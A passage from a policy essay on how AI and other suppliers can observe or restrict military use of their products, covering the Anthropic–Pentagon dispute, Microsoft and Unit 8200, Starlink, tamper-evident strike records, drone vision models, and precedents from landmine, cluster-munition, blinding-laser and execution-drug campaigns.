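| The supplier's own cloud | The account, the times and volume of use, and the requests and answers if the contract lets it scan or keep them | Filter requests, change the model, suspend the account |
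| A classified network run by the customer | Only what the customer or cleared staff pass on | Decide what goes into the next version, which the customer may decline to install |
| A contractor's product | The contractor's account and total traffic if the product calls the supplier's cloud, otherwise nothing | Suspend the contractor, which may cut off all of its customers |
| A disconnected device | Nothing, unless somebody later returns the device's records | Nothing |

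Account terms help only at sign-up, when they can require a customer to identify itself and state its purpose, and even then a contractor's name on the account may conceal dozens of military units. Logs are more informative, because a series of requests to match radar emissions with munitions would look very different from requests to summarise maintenance manuals. But even a complete log on the supplier's cloud doesn't record what happens after the model answers, when an officer studies the answer or a program passes it to the drones.

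A model's refusals are mainly a safeguard, but they can also show the supplier how the model is being used. On the supplier's cloud, a cluster of refused requests can prompt somebody to call the customer. On a closed network, the operator sees the refusals but the supplier doesn't. A supplier also loses this information when it lifts a safeguard, because the model no longer refuses the requests that the safeguard covered. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users in their work with the Pentagon, which was then on unclassified systems.

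Staff with security clearances can do some of this checking, because an engineer who works alongside the customer may see how the parts fit together. But the engineer sees only the projects the government grants access to, and secrecy law may forbid telling managers who lack a clearance. A contract can name a few cleared people at the company to whom the engineer may report a concern, and an official who must answer it.

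In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) look at the same arrangement from the army's side. They argue that a state should control the logs, the choice of version and the rules for refusal, and treat the supplier's model as a replaceable part. They worry about "audit asymmetry", in which an army can't reconstruct why a supplier's system suppressed or refused an answer. Their design would correct this by moving the evidence to the state, but a supplier trying to enforce a limit would then see even less than it does now. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this.

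### Venezuela, Unit 8200 and Starlink

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Press reports in February said the forces had used Claude, which the Pentagon obtained through Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a counterpart at Palantir whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

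The two accounts may describe the same conversation, since one person can hear another's technical question as an objection. Either way, Anthropic had no log to consult, because its model ran on a classified network inside a contractor's product. Nobody has publicly shown that the raid involved an autonomous weapon or mass surveillance of Americans, so there may have been no breach to find. The company withdrew nothing, but the episode had a lasting effect on its relationship with the government. The official said the Pentagon was considering cutting its ties with Anthropic, and the government later used the episode in court. A supplier that wants to ask such questions should have that right, and a named person to ask, written into the contract before any operation takes place.

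Microsoft had much more information to work with, though it too started with someone else's discovery. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some of their sources said that intelligence from the recordings had helped to choose bombing targets. In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

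After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but had not opened the customer's stored content because of its privacy commitments. He said the company had found support for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands in August. The decision ended Microsoft's part in the project, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance.

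Microsoft's case suggests that a supplier can check whether a customer is keeping to a limit without reading the customer's files. Billing records can show that a customer is storing far more data than its stated purpose needs, though they can't prove what the files contain. Microsoft had those records before the journalists published, but it seems to have lacked a reason to compare them.

SpaceX can see where its Starlink terminals are, because its satellite internet network needs each terminal's location to serve it. Ukraine relied on Starlink from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion and put terminals on drones so that pilots could steer them from far away. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said that SpaceX would otherwise have been complicit in a major act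 of war. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Ukraine had used Starlink in ways that no agreement covered, and that SpaceX had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. She mentioned press reports about such drones but did not describe the steps.

The refusal in 2022 reportedly left the sea drones without a connection before they reached their targets. The effect of the 2023 measures is harder to establish, because Ukraine kept flying heavy bomber drones with Starlink terminals on board. In early 2026 Russian forces were also using terminals on attack drones. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX restricted terminals moving at the speed of a drone in flight, then cut off those in Ukraine that the Ukrainian authorities had not registered. Ukrainian officials reported serious disruption to Russian units. SpaceX could act this quickly because it could always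 see each terminal's location and speed. It could not see what a terminal was being used for, so it needed Ukraine to list its own terminals.

Starlink's limits concerned remotely controlled weapons, which a person steers over the link. Such limits can work against efforts to keep people in control of attacks. If an army expects a supplier to cut its connection or an enemy to jam it, it has more reason to buy drones that can complete an attack without one.

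### Records that nobody can quietly change

Even if neither inspectors nor suppliers can watch an attack, the army could keep a record that others can trust later. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed this in 2013. The army would record the data behind each attack, the operator's action and the officer responsible. It would keep the record secret and give the treaty's organisation only a hash of it. If someone later disputed an attack, the army would show inspectors the record, and they could recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had altered the record.

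Each record can also include the hash of the one before, which protects the whole series. If someone changed the record of Tuesday's first strike, every later hash that day would change too, and none would match the hashes the organisation already held. Such a record is called tamper-evident because people can still alter it, but the alteration can be detected.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. Suppose an army has registered 1,000 engagements, 20 of which lacked the required approval. Inspectors who choose 50 records at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 150 records, the chance is about 96 per cent. The army can't replace records after learning which ones were chosen, because it committed to their contents when it handed over the hashes.

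This arithmetic covers only the attacks that the army recorded. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was registered, but not that it was complete or true when it was created. Inspectors would need to compare the records with other evidence, such as how many munitions the army had bought and how many it still held, or reports of explosions that matched no entry. Munitions without a link to the ground station pose a further problem, because the station can't record anything after the launch.

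An accurate record also helps only if the rule is precise. A record of an officer pressing "approve" after four seconds proves a breach of a ten-minute minimum, but not of a requirement to use "appropriate" judgment.

Some proposals would go further and check the rule during the mission. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want every AI system, expressly including autonomous weapons, entered in a register under an identified legal person, with machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates each time the system acts. In the valley, such software could stop a dive outside the marked coordinates or after the fortieth minute, and record the stop. It could not judge whether an attack was proportionate. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

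Who keeps the hashes may decide whether anyone adopts these ideas. An army is unlikely to send them to a supplier it suspects of wanting a veto, and the CCW's two-person unit has neither the mandate nor the staff to hold them. A military inspector general or a legislature's audit office could start by keeping the hashes for one country's weapons. Either office would already have staff with security clearances and would not need the consent of 127 other governments.

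## What a refusing supplier can prevent

A supplier's limit may change nothing on the battlefield even if the customer fully obeys it, because the weapon never needed the supplier's product or because another firm sells a similar one. How much a refusal prevents therefore depends on what software autonomous weapons contain and how quickly an army can replace it.

### What runs on the drone

Many of the strike drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that units add AI to a drone by attaching a module with a chip and sometimes a camera. The pilot marks an object on the screen, such as a lorry, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if jamming cuts the link. Developers call this last-mile targeting.

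CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Many of the people interviewed make or use these drones, so the figures may overstate the improvement. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose vision modules cost about $70 each, claims a similar rise based on one brigade's preliminary results.

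These modules run small vision models rather than language models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) puts the Ukrainian models at millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That is about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. At one byte per parameter, a vision model with 3 million parameters takes up 3 megabytes, and a language model with 3 billion takes up 3 gigabytes. The models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell are larger still and run in data centres. A drone could use one only over a data link, and autonomy is most useful when the link has failed. Even with a good link, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres while waiting one second for an answer.

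Ukrainian developers often start from software that anyone can download. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that they have retrained public models on combat data. The Kyiv Independent names YOLOv8, a free program that detects objects in images. Joseph Redmon, who created the first YOLO versions with colleagues, said in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other developers published a fourth version two months later.

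A ban by a language-model developer reaches different parts of a weapon to very different degrees:

| Function | What usually performs it | What the ban can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target that a pilot has marked | Image tracking or a small vision model on board | Nothing |
| Recognising a type of vehicle | A small vision model on board | Nothing |
| Homing in on a radar | Software that compares signals with a library | Nothing |
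| Sorting intelligence and proposing targets | Several programs in a headquarters, including language models | The language model's share |
| Dividing tasks among a swarm | Planning software, much of it experimental | Only a language model added to it |
| Writing the weapon's software | Engineers, often with AI coding tools | The coding help, if the ban covers design |

The last row can matter more than a drafter might expect. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's Emil Michael complained on CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The terms he described are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic defended in the negotiation. A ban on development would stop an engineer from using Claude to write a drone's tracking code, even if the drone never runs Claude,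 but the engineer could still use a rival's coding tool.

The distinction between the two kinds of model may also change, because chips are improving and small language models can already run on some of the computers that drones carry. But a developer who wanted a language model on a drone could choose an open-weight one, so the ban would still restrict little of the weapon.

### Confirmed attacks and claims

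At the November conference in Geneva, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that killer robots already exist, and Brazil's delegate said that armies already use autonomous weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine. Both claims are true if those terms include mines, ships' guns and radar-hunting munitions. There is much less public evidence of drones that pick out vehicles or people by themselves.

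In Ukraine, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in March 2025, and people still decided whether to attack. It describes a December 2024 assault near the village of Lyptsi in which Ukraine used dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. *Ukranian Drones*, a field account from 2025, describes combat flights by the Bumblebee, a drone it calls semi-autonomous. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. RBC-Ukraine reported that by November 2026 operators were increasingly giving tasks to groups of drones rather than piloting each one.

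One reason for caution is that the software can tell a tank from a human but still can't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, as Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told The Kyiv Independent.

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an analyst who says Russian drones increasingly pursue a target after an operator has chosen it. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. It based this claim on captured equipment, from which it is easier to learn what a drone contains than what it did in a particular attack. Ukraine also has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming.

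Israel's Harpy, the radar-hunting munition Sari used as his example, has been on sale since the 1990s and selects its own targets without a language model. Israeli forces use language models for intelligence work. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products had risen steeply after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. This work may lead to an air strike, but a person orders the strike.

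China bought Harpys in the 1990s, so it has owned autonomous weapons for about thirty years. Claims about its newer drones rest largely on advertising, which is weak evidence of how well they work. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Gupta and Reddie point to Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a vision model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is evidence that somebody wanted to recognise these targets and could do so with a small model, but not that anyone put the model into a missile.

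There is no public evidence from these four countries that a language model has chosen a target and attacked it without a person's approval. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons therefore restricts what armies may want to do later more than what they do now.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude is the best available evidence of how long it takes to replace a language model. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and officials expected removing it to be complex, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Sources doubted that xAI's Grok was an equal substitute.

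The removal order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the chief information officer would consider exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists".

Replacing the model was difficult largely because of what people had built around it. Maven, the targeting software, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, hoping the two sides would settle.

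Replacing Anthropic's products took less time than Saunders feared but longer than the six months Hegseth ordered. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 10 September Michael told journalists that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth set the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

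MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* gives a different account of the final months, citing people familiar with the work who said the department had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several said that staff used it through Maven, which seems to conflict with Michael's "months ago" unless they meant an earlier period. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael's answer was narrower than the department's statement that it had stopped. He said only that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks Anthropic refused.

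Most of the evidence on model quality comes from people with an interest in the answer. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations, but Palantir runs Maven and would be unlikely to admit problems publicly. In March a contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok answered the same question inconsistently. Rival models improved between March and September, so both the contractor's account and the later ones may be accurate.

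Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the intelligence analysis, planning and coding that made up nearly all of the work. The Pentagon lost those services because it excluded the company, so the loss doesn't measure the effect of Anthropic's two exceptions. The exceptions alone would have denied the Pentagon only the uses it said it didn't want.

The phase-out also weakened the position of the next supplier that refuses. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model from any company, and the department now wants several on every network. In August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Because the department can switch between these three models, it would lose much less if one supplier refused.

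### Meta's ban on military use

A developer that has published a model's parameters can't take them back. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model from 2023. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions.

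Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could do little else, because the researchers already had the file and a Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey an American court. Within days, Meta exempted American agencies from the ban, which until then had mostly kept out the customers most likely to obey it.

ChatBIT was a decision-support system at most, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese army put it into service. A perfectly enforced ban on Llama would now deny the Chinese army very little, because Chinese companies have since released stronger open-weight models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

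### A rough estimate

One can estimate what a refusal costs an army by multiplying two numbers:

*loss = share of a function that depends on the supplier × months needed to replace it*

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Share | Months | Loss, in months of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model sorts intelligence, and its supplier stops overnight | 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| The same, but every rival also refuses and the army builds its own model | 40% | 24 | 9.6 |
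| A drone depends on one firm's vision model, and engineers retrain a free one in a week | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same drone, but the army has a substitute ready to install | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the army loses as much as it would by going without the whole function for 2.4 months. The drone depends far more on its vision model than the headquarters does on its language model, but the army loses almost nothing if the vision model's supplier refuses, because a substitute is readily available.

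The formula assumes that none of the lost share is replaced until the last day. If replacements arrive steadily over the six months, the loss is half as large, 1.2 months. If the supplier keeps working until its successor is ready, the loss is close to zero. Anthropic offered that kind of transition, and in many offices Claude kept running for months. The Pentagon's seven months is therefore an upper estimate of the replacement time. Nobody has published a figure for the lost share.

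The most important omission is the quality of the replacement. If the replacement does the same 40 per cent of the work but does it 10 per cent worse for three years, the loss grows by 0.4 × 0.1 × 36, or about 1.4 months, which is more than half of the original loss. A better replacement would turn this added loss into a gain. A refusal can also raise costs, because an army with fewer willing suppliers may pay more, and recertification costs money even when no work stops.

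The formula also leaves out what other firms learn. Within days of the blacklisting, an investor quoted by Capital Brief said that his defence companies were replacing Claude. The billions of dollars in business that Anthropic says it lost would discourage most boards from following its example. But the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so a board could also conclude that a supplier can survive a refusal. Refusing may help a company hire engineers who would not work on weapons, as Google's promise once did, but it may also drive away those who want to work on defence, and there are no reliable figures for either effect.

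Finally, a refusal that weakens the army may not protect civilians. It could make attacks worse for them if the missing 40 per cent included checking target lists for hospitals.

### When refusal moves the work and when it matters

Many people object that a firm that refuses alone only hands the work to less careful firms, and the events of 2026 are good evidence for this. Eight companies agreed to supply classified networks "for lawful operational use", and the rivals whose contract terms are known accepted weaker limits than Anthropic's. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a request can be sensible, since many refusals are mistakes, but it gives an advantage to the supplier that restricts least. A careful firm that leaves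 also loses any influence it had over testing and training.

This argument is right when a substitute of similar quality is ready, the customer is free to choose it, and the careful firm would have made the weapon safer by staying. The third condition may not hold if the firm's model runs on a closed network under a contract that allows every lawful use, because the firm would then have little influence over the weapon. If Anthropic had stayed on the Pentagon's terms, a brigade could have connected Claude to a swarm without the company knowing.

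Defenders of refusal can argue that it delays deployment. A seven-month delay is useful if someone uses it to, for example, pass a law or finish a test showing that the weapon confuses buses with launchers, but it is worth little if the army then resumes the same plan. Delay fits Amodei's argument quite well, because he objected that the technology was not yet reliable, and that can change in a few months. It does much less for someone who objects to autonomous killing in principle.

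Scarcity can also give a supplier leverage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that on 1 May Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, a "separate national security moment". One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos throughout the dispute. The government was evidently more flexible about a product it couldn't easily get elsewhere. But there is no public sign that Anthropic used this leverage to win acceptance of its two exceptions, and a lead over rivals may last only months.

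The second row of the estimate suggests that a joint refusal would have the largest effect, but the army needs only one willing firm. Suppose eight firms could supply a model to direct a swarm, and each is 80 per cent likely to refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight refuse is only about 17 per cent. In practice, their decisions are not independent. A public pledge by the leading firms might make the others more likely to refuse, while a punishment like the one Anthropic received makes them less likely to. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree about whom to supply. Even if all eight refused, the army could use an open-weight model if one were good enough for the task.

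None of these conditions holds for the vision model on a cheap drone. The software is free, though the chip is harder to obtain. Gupta and Reddie identify the chip in Ukrainian drones as Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and American export controls reinforced that ban, yet Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in Russia's V2U drone three years later. China's government has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, according to CSIS, but Ukraine still built nearly 2 million drones in 2024.

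## Mines and cluster munitions: limits without the largest military powers

American chips had turned up in a foreign weapon before Nvidia's did. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese landmine that contained a Motorola chip. The United States, China and Russia stayed out of both the 1997 treaty that banned such mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Both cases therefore show what suppliers and willing states can achieve without the largest military powers.

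### Landmines

At a review conference that ended in May 1996, the CCW's parties agreed that antipersonnel mines must be detectable and that mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves, but they could not reach consensus on a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, under rules that allowed voting. The United States ignored these talks at first and later proposed five amendments, which the participants rejected, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank. In December 1997 governments signed the Ottawa treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines.

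In *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had supplied mines, their parts or the systems that scatter them. It asked each company to renounce such work. Seventeen agreed, seventeen refused and thirteen did not reply in writing. Motorola was the first to agree, in mid-1996. It promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and several smaller firms copied this wording. Motorola also sent its subsidiaries a 40-page manual on the new policy.

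Campaigners stigmatized companies by linking their names to a weapon that maimed children, which made even a small sale embarrassing. This worked best on companies that earned little from mines. Human Rights Watch found no American company that seemed to earn a significant part of its income from them, but Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million in mine contracts in ten years, refused to rule out future mine work. Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker, at first reserved the right to supply parts again. Its majority owner was the Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home. Norwegian journalists asked the government about the contradiction, and within days the company promised not to supply parts.

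The United States then made no more antipersonnel mines for decades, but the pledges can't explain why production stopped. The last contracts had ended by November 1996, and in a 1994 document the Pentagon expected to buy no mines before 2005. *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about corporations, adds that American stockpiles were full, and Congress had suspended exports in 1992. The seventeen companies made their pledges when the Pentagon was not ordering any mines. The pledges might have made it harder to restart production, but the Pentagon did not try. It still has about three million mines, and on 19 December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the American ban on using them, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobby group FCNL.

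The treaty's effect on its own members is easier to show. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties. Of these, 94 have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 have cleared all known minefields. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, which never joined, still use mines. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, compared with an estimated 26,000 mine victims a year in the 1990s. The recent figure includes only recorded cases, while the older one is an estimate, so the true fall may be smaller. Wars in heavily mined countries such as Angola and Cambodia ended in the meantime, which would have reduced the toll even without a treaty.

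### Withdrawals on Russia's border

Five European states that border Russia have left the mine ban. In the table, the years they joined come mostly from Delval and Rogers's *Legality and Reality* (2026), and the other dates from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) and the mine-clearance charity MAG.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
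| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the four ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, but did not claim that mines had become safer for civilians. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase would equal about a quarter of all the mines the treaty's parties have destroyed.

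The withdrawals support the objection that a ban without the main military powers puts their neighbours at a disadvantage. Russia has mined Ukraine extensively, and its neighbours could not prepare to lay mines in response while they remained in the treaty. Yet Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, so the threat alone does not determine whether a state leaves.

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a state that gives notice during an armed conflict remains bound by the treaty until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including some dropped by drones. The withdrawal clause gave other governments a legal ground to object but did not stop the army from using mines. It may also have encouraged the other five states to withdraw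 while they were still at peace.

### Cluster munitions

In November 2006 the CCW's parties again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, this time on cluster munitions. Norway started separate talks, and in May 2008 the participants adopted a convention that bans the weapons completely. It now has 112 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). This record may partly reflect who joined, since a government that expected to need the weapons had reason to stay out.

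The convention forbids its parties to help anyone make cluster munitions, and several have passed laws against investing in the manufacturers. Banks and pension funds in those countries began to exclude such companies. The American conglomerate Textron was an obvious target. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in the company, though most of its business was unrelated to cluster bombs.

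Textron announced the end of its cluster bomb production on 30 August 2016. In May, the US government had suspended further transfers to Saudi Arabia, which had used Textron's bombs in Yemen. In a filing quoted by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the company cited fewer orders and a "political environment" that made sales approvals hard to obtain. AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016) reported that a spokesman also defended the bomb as "smart" and "reliable". Textron was making the bombs only for foreign customers, so the loss of orders and export approvals could explain its decision without pressure from investors. Stigma may still have contributed indirectly by making officials reluctant to approve the sales.

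Northrop Grumman is a better example of the effect of stigma, because it gave up a contract that its customer still wanted. The company had acquired the contract, to test the shelf life of American cluster munitions, when it bought another firm. In January 2021 it announced that it would end this work, and its chief executive reportedly mentioned the implications for human rights (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

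Stigma also affected the Israeli company Elbit, which cancelled a new cluster shell, the M999, after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention. But the Israeli government had set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, with no restriction on making cluster weapons. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the US Army adopted the M999 under the name XM1208 and signed a $210 million deal with Tomer in September 2025. The Israeli government is Tomer's only shareholder and wants the shell made, so foreign pension funds cannot put pressure on the company by selling shares.

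In *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, Basmaci and Chappell put the contract's ceiling at $829.1 million. They add that in December 2025 the Army began looking for American firms that could make 30,000 of these shells a year.

The Pentagon kept large stocks of older cluster munitions throughout the nine years between Textron's announcement and the Tomer contract. From 2023 the Biden administration sent some of them to Ukraine, which required waiving a legal restriction on exports at least seven times. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 more from Turkey to Ukraine. Handicap International notes that a Bulgarian company would be involved, although Bulgaria is a party to the convention. A supplier that stops production does little to limit an army that already has large stocks, and a party to the treaty may find its own territory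 or companies involved in transfers by a state outside it.

The United States set its own reliability limit instead of joining the ban. A 2008 policy gave it until 2019 to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, but the first Trump administration relaxed the policy in 2017 because replacements were late. The Army says the XM1208 complies with its policy. The maker of an earlier Israeli model, the M85, claimed a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 per cent, but researchers who studied its use in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10 per cent had failed to explode.

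The XM1208 carries nine bomblets, so 30,000 shells would contain 270,000. A failure rate of 1 per cent would leave 2,700 duds, and a rate of 10 per cent would leave 27,000. The new shell has more safety devices than the M85 and may leave fewer duds, but nobody has published its failure rate in combat. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons also depends on reliability, and would face the same dispute over whose tests to accept.

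### Blinding lasers

The CCW's parties did reach consensus on one weapon. In October 1995, at the same review conference where they failed to ban mines, they adopted a protocol prohibiting the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently.

The Pentagon was developing lasers that could damage eyes and had long resisted a ban. The ICRC had gathered doctors and military experts to describe the effects of such injuries, and Human Rights Watch had publicised the American programmes. In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind, and the following month the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. A Chinese state company advertised a portable blinding laser at arms fairs that year. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined the protocol banning blinding lasers, though the United States did not join until 2009.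 There is no public evidence that any army has used such lasers widely.

The early date helped, because no army had yet built its tactics around blinding lasers. The protocol also required little of armies, which kept their laser rangefinders, target markers and lasers that disable sensors. It does not forbid accidental blinding by any of these. A blinding laser offered few advantages over a rifle, and every army could imagine an enemy using one against its own pilots. Mines, by contrast, were cheap and already in most arsenals, which may be why the same delegates could not ban them.

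### Execution drugs

Private companies have also tried to limit governments' power to kill outside war. Most American states that execute prisoners do so by lethal injection, using drugs that hospitals also need.

Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in January 2011. It had planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that no prison would use the drug for executions. American states switched to pentobarbital, and in July 2011 its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, told distributors not to supply prisons. The European Union then required licences to export such drugs. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, imposed similar controls on seven products. More than 20 other companies already had such rules.

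In Missouri, the suppliers' position was stronger because hospitals needed the same drug. The state planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic that came mostly from Europe. The execution could have led the EU to restrict exports to American hospitals, and in October 2013 the governor called off the execution.

But the states found substitutes:

- They bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix small batches to order, and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret.
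- They used other drugs, such as the sedative midazolam. In 2014 Oklahoma used it on Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after the execution began.
- They changed the method. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, largely because it could not obtain the drugs, and resumed after it passed a secrecy law. Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but rose above 40 in 2025. The earlier fall also happened because juries had been imposing far fewer death sentences since the late 1990s and courts had stopped some executions over the new drugs.

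The companies kept most of their own products out of execution chambers, which was all they had promised. They could not end executions, and some prisoners may have suffered more from the substitutes. Opponents of the death penalty can reply that the states chose those methods and that the delays gave some prisoners time to win their appeals. Refusing to sell also cost the companies almost nothing, since prisons bought so little.

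### Where autonomous weapons differ

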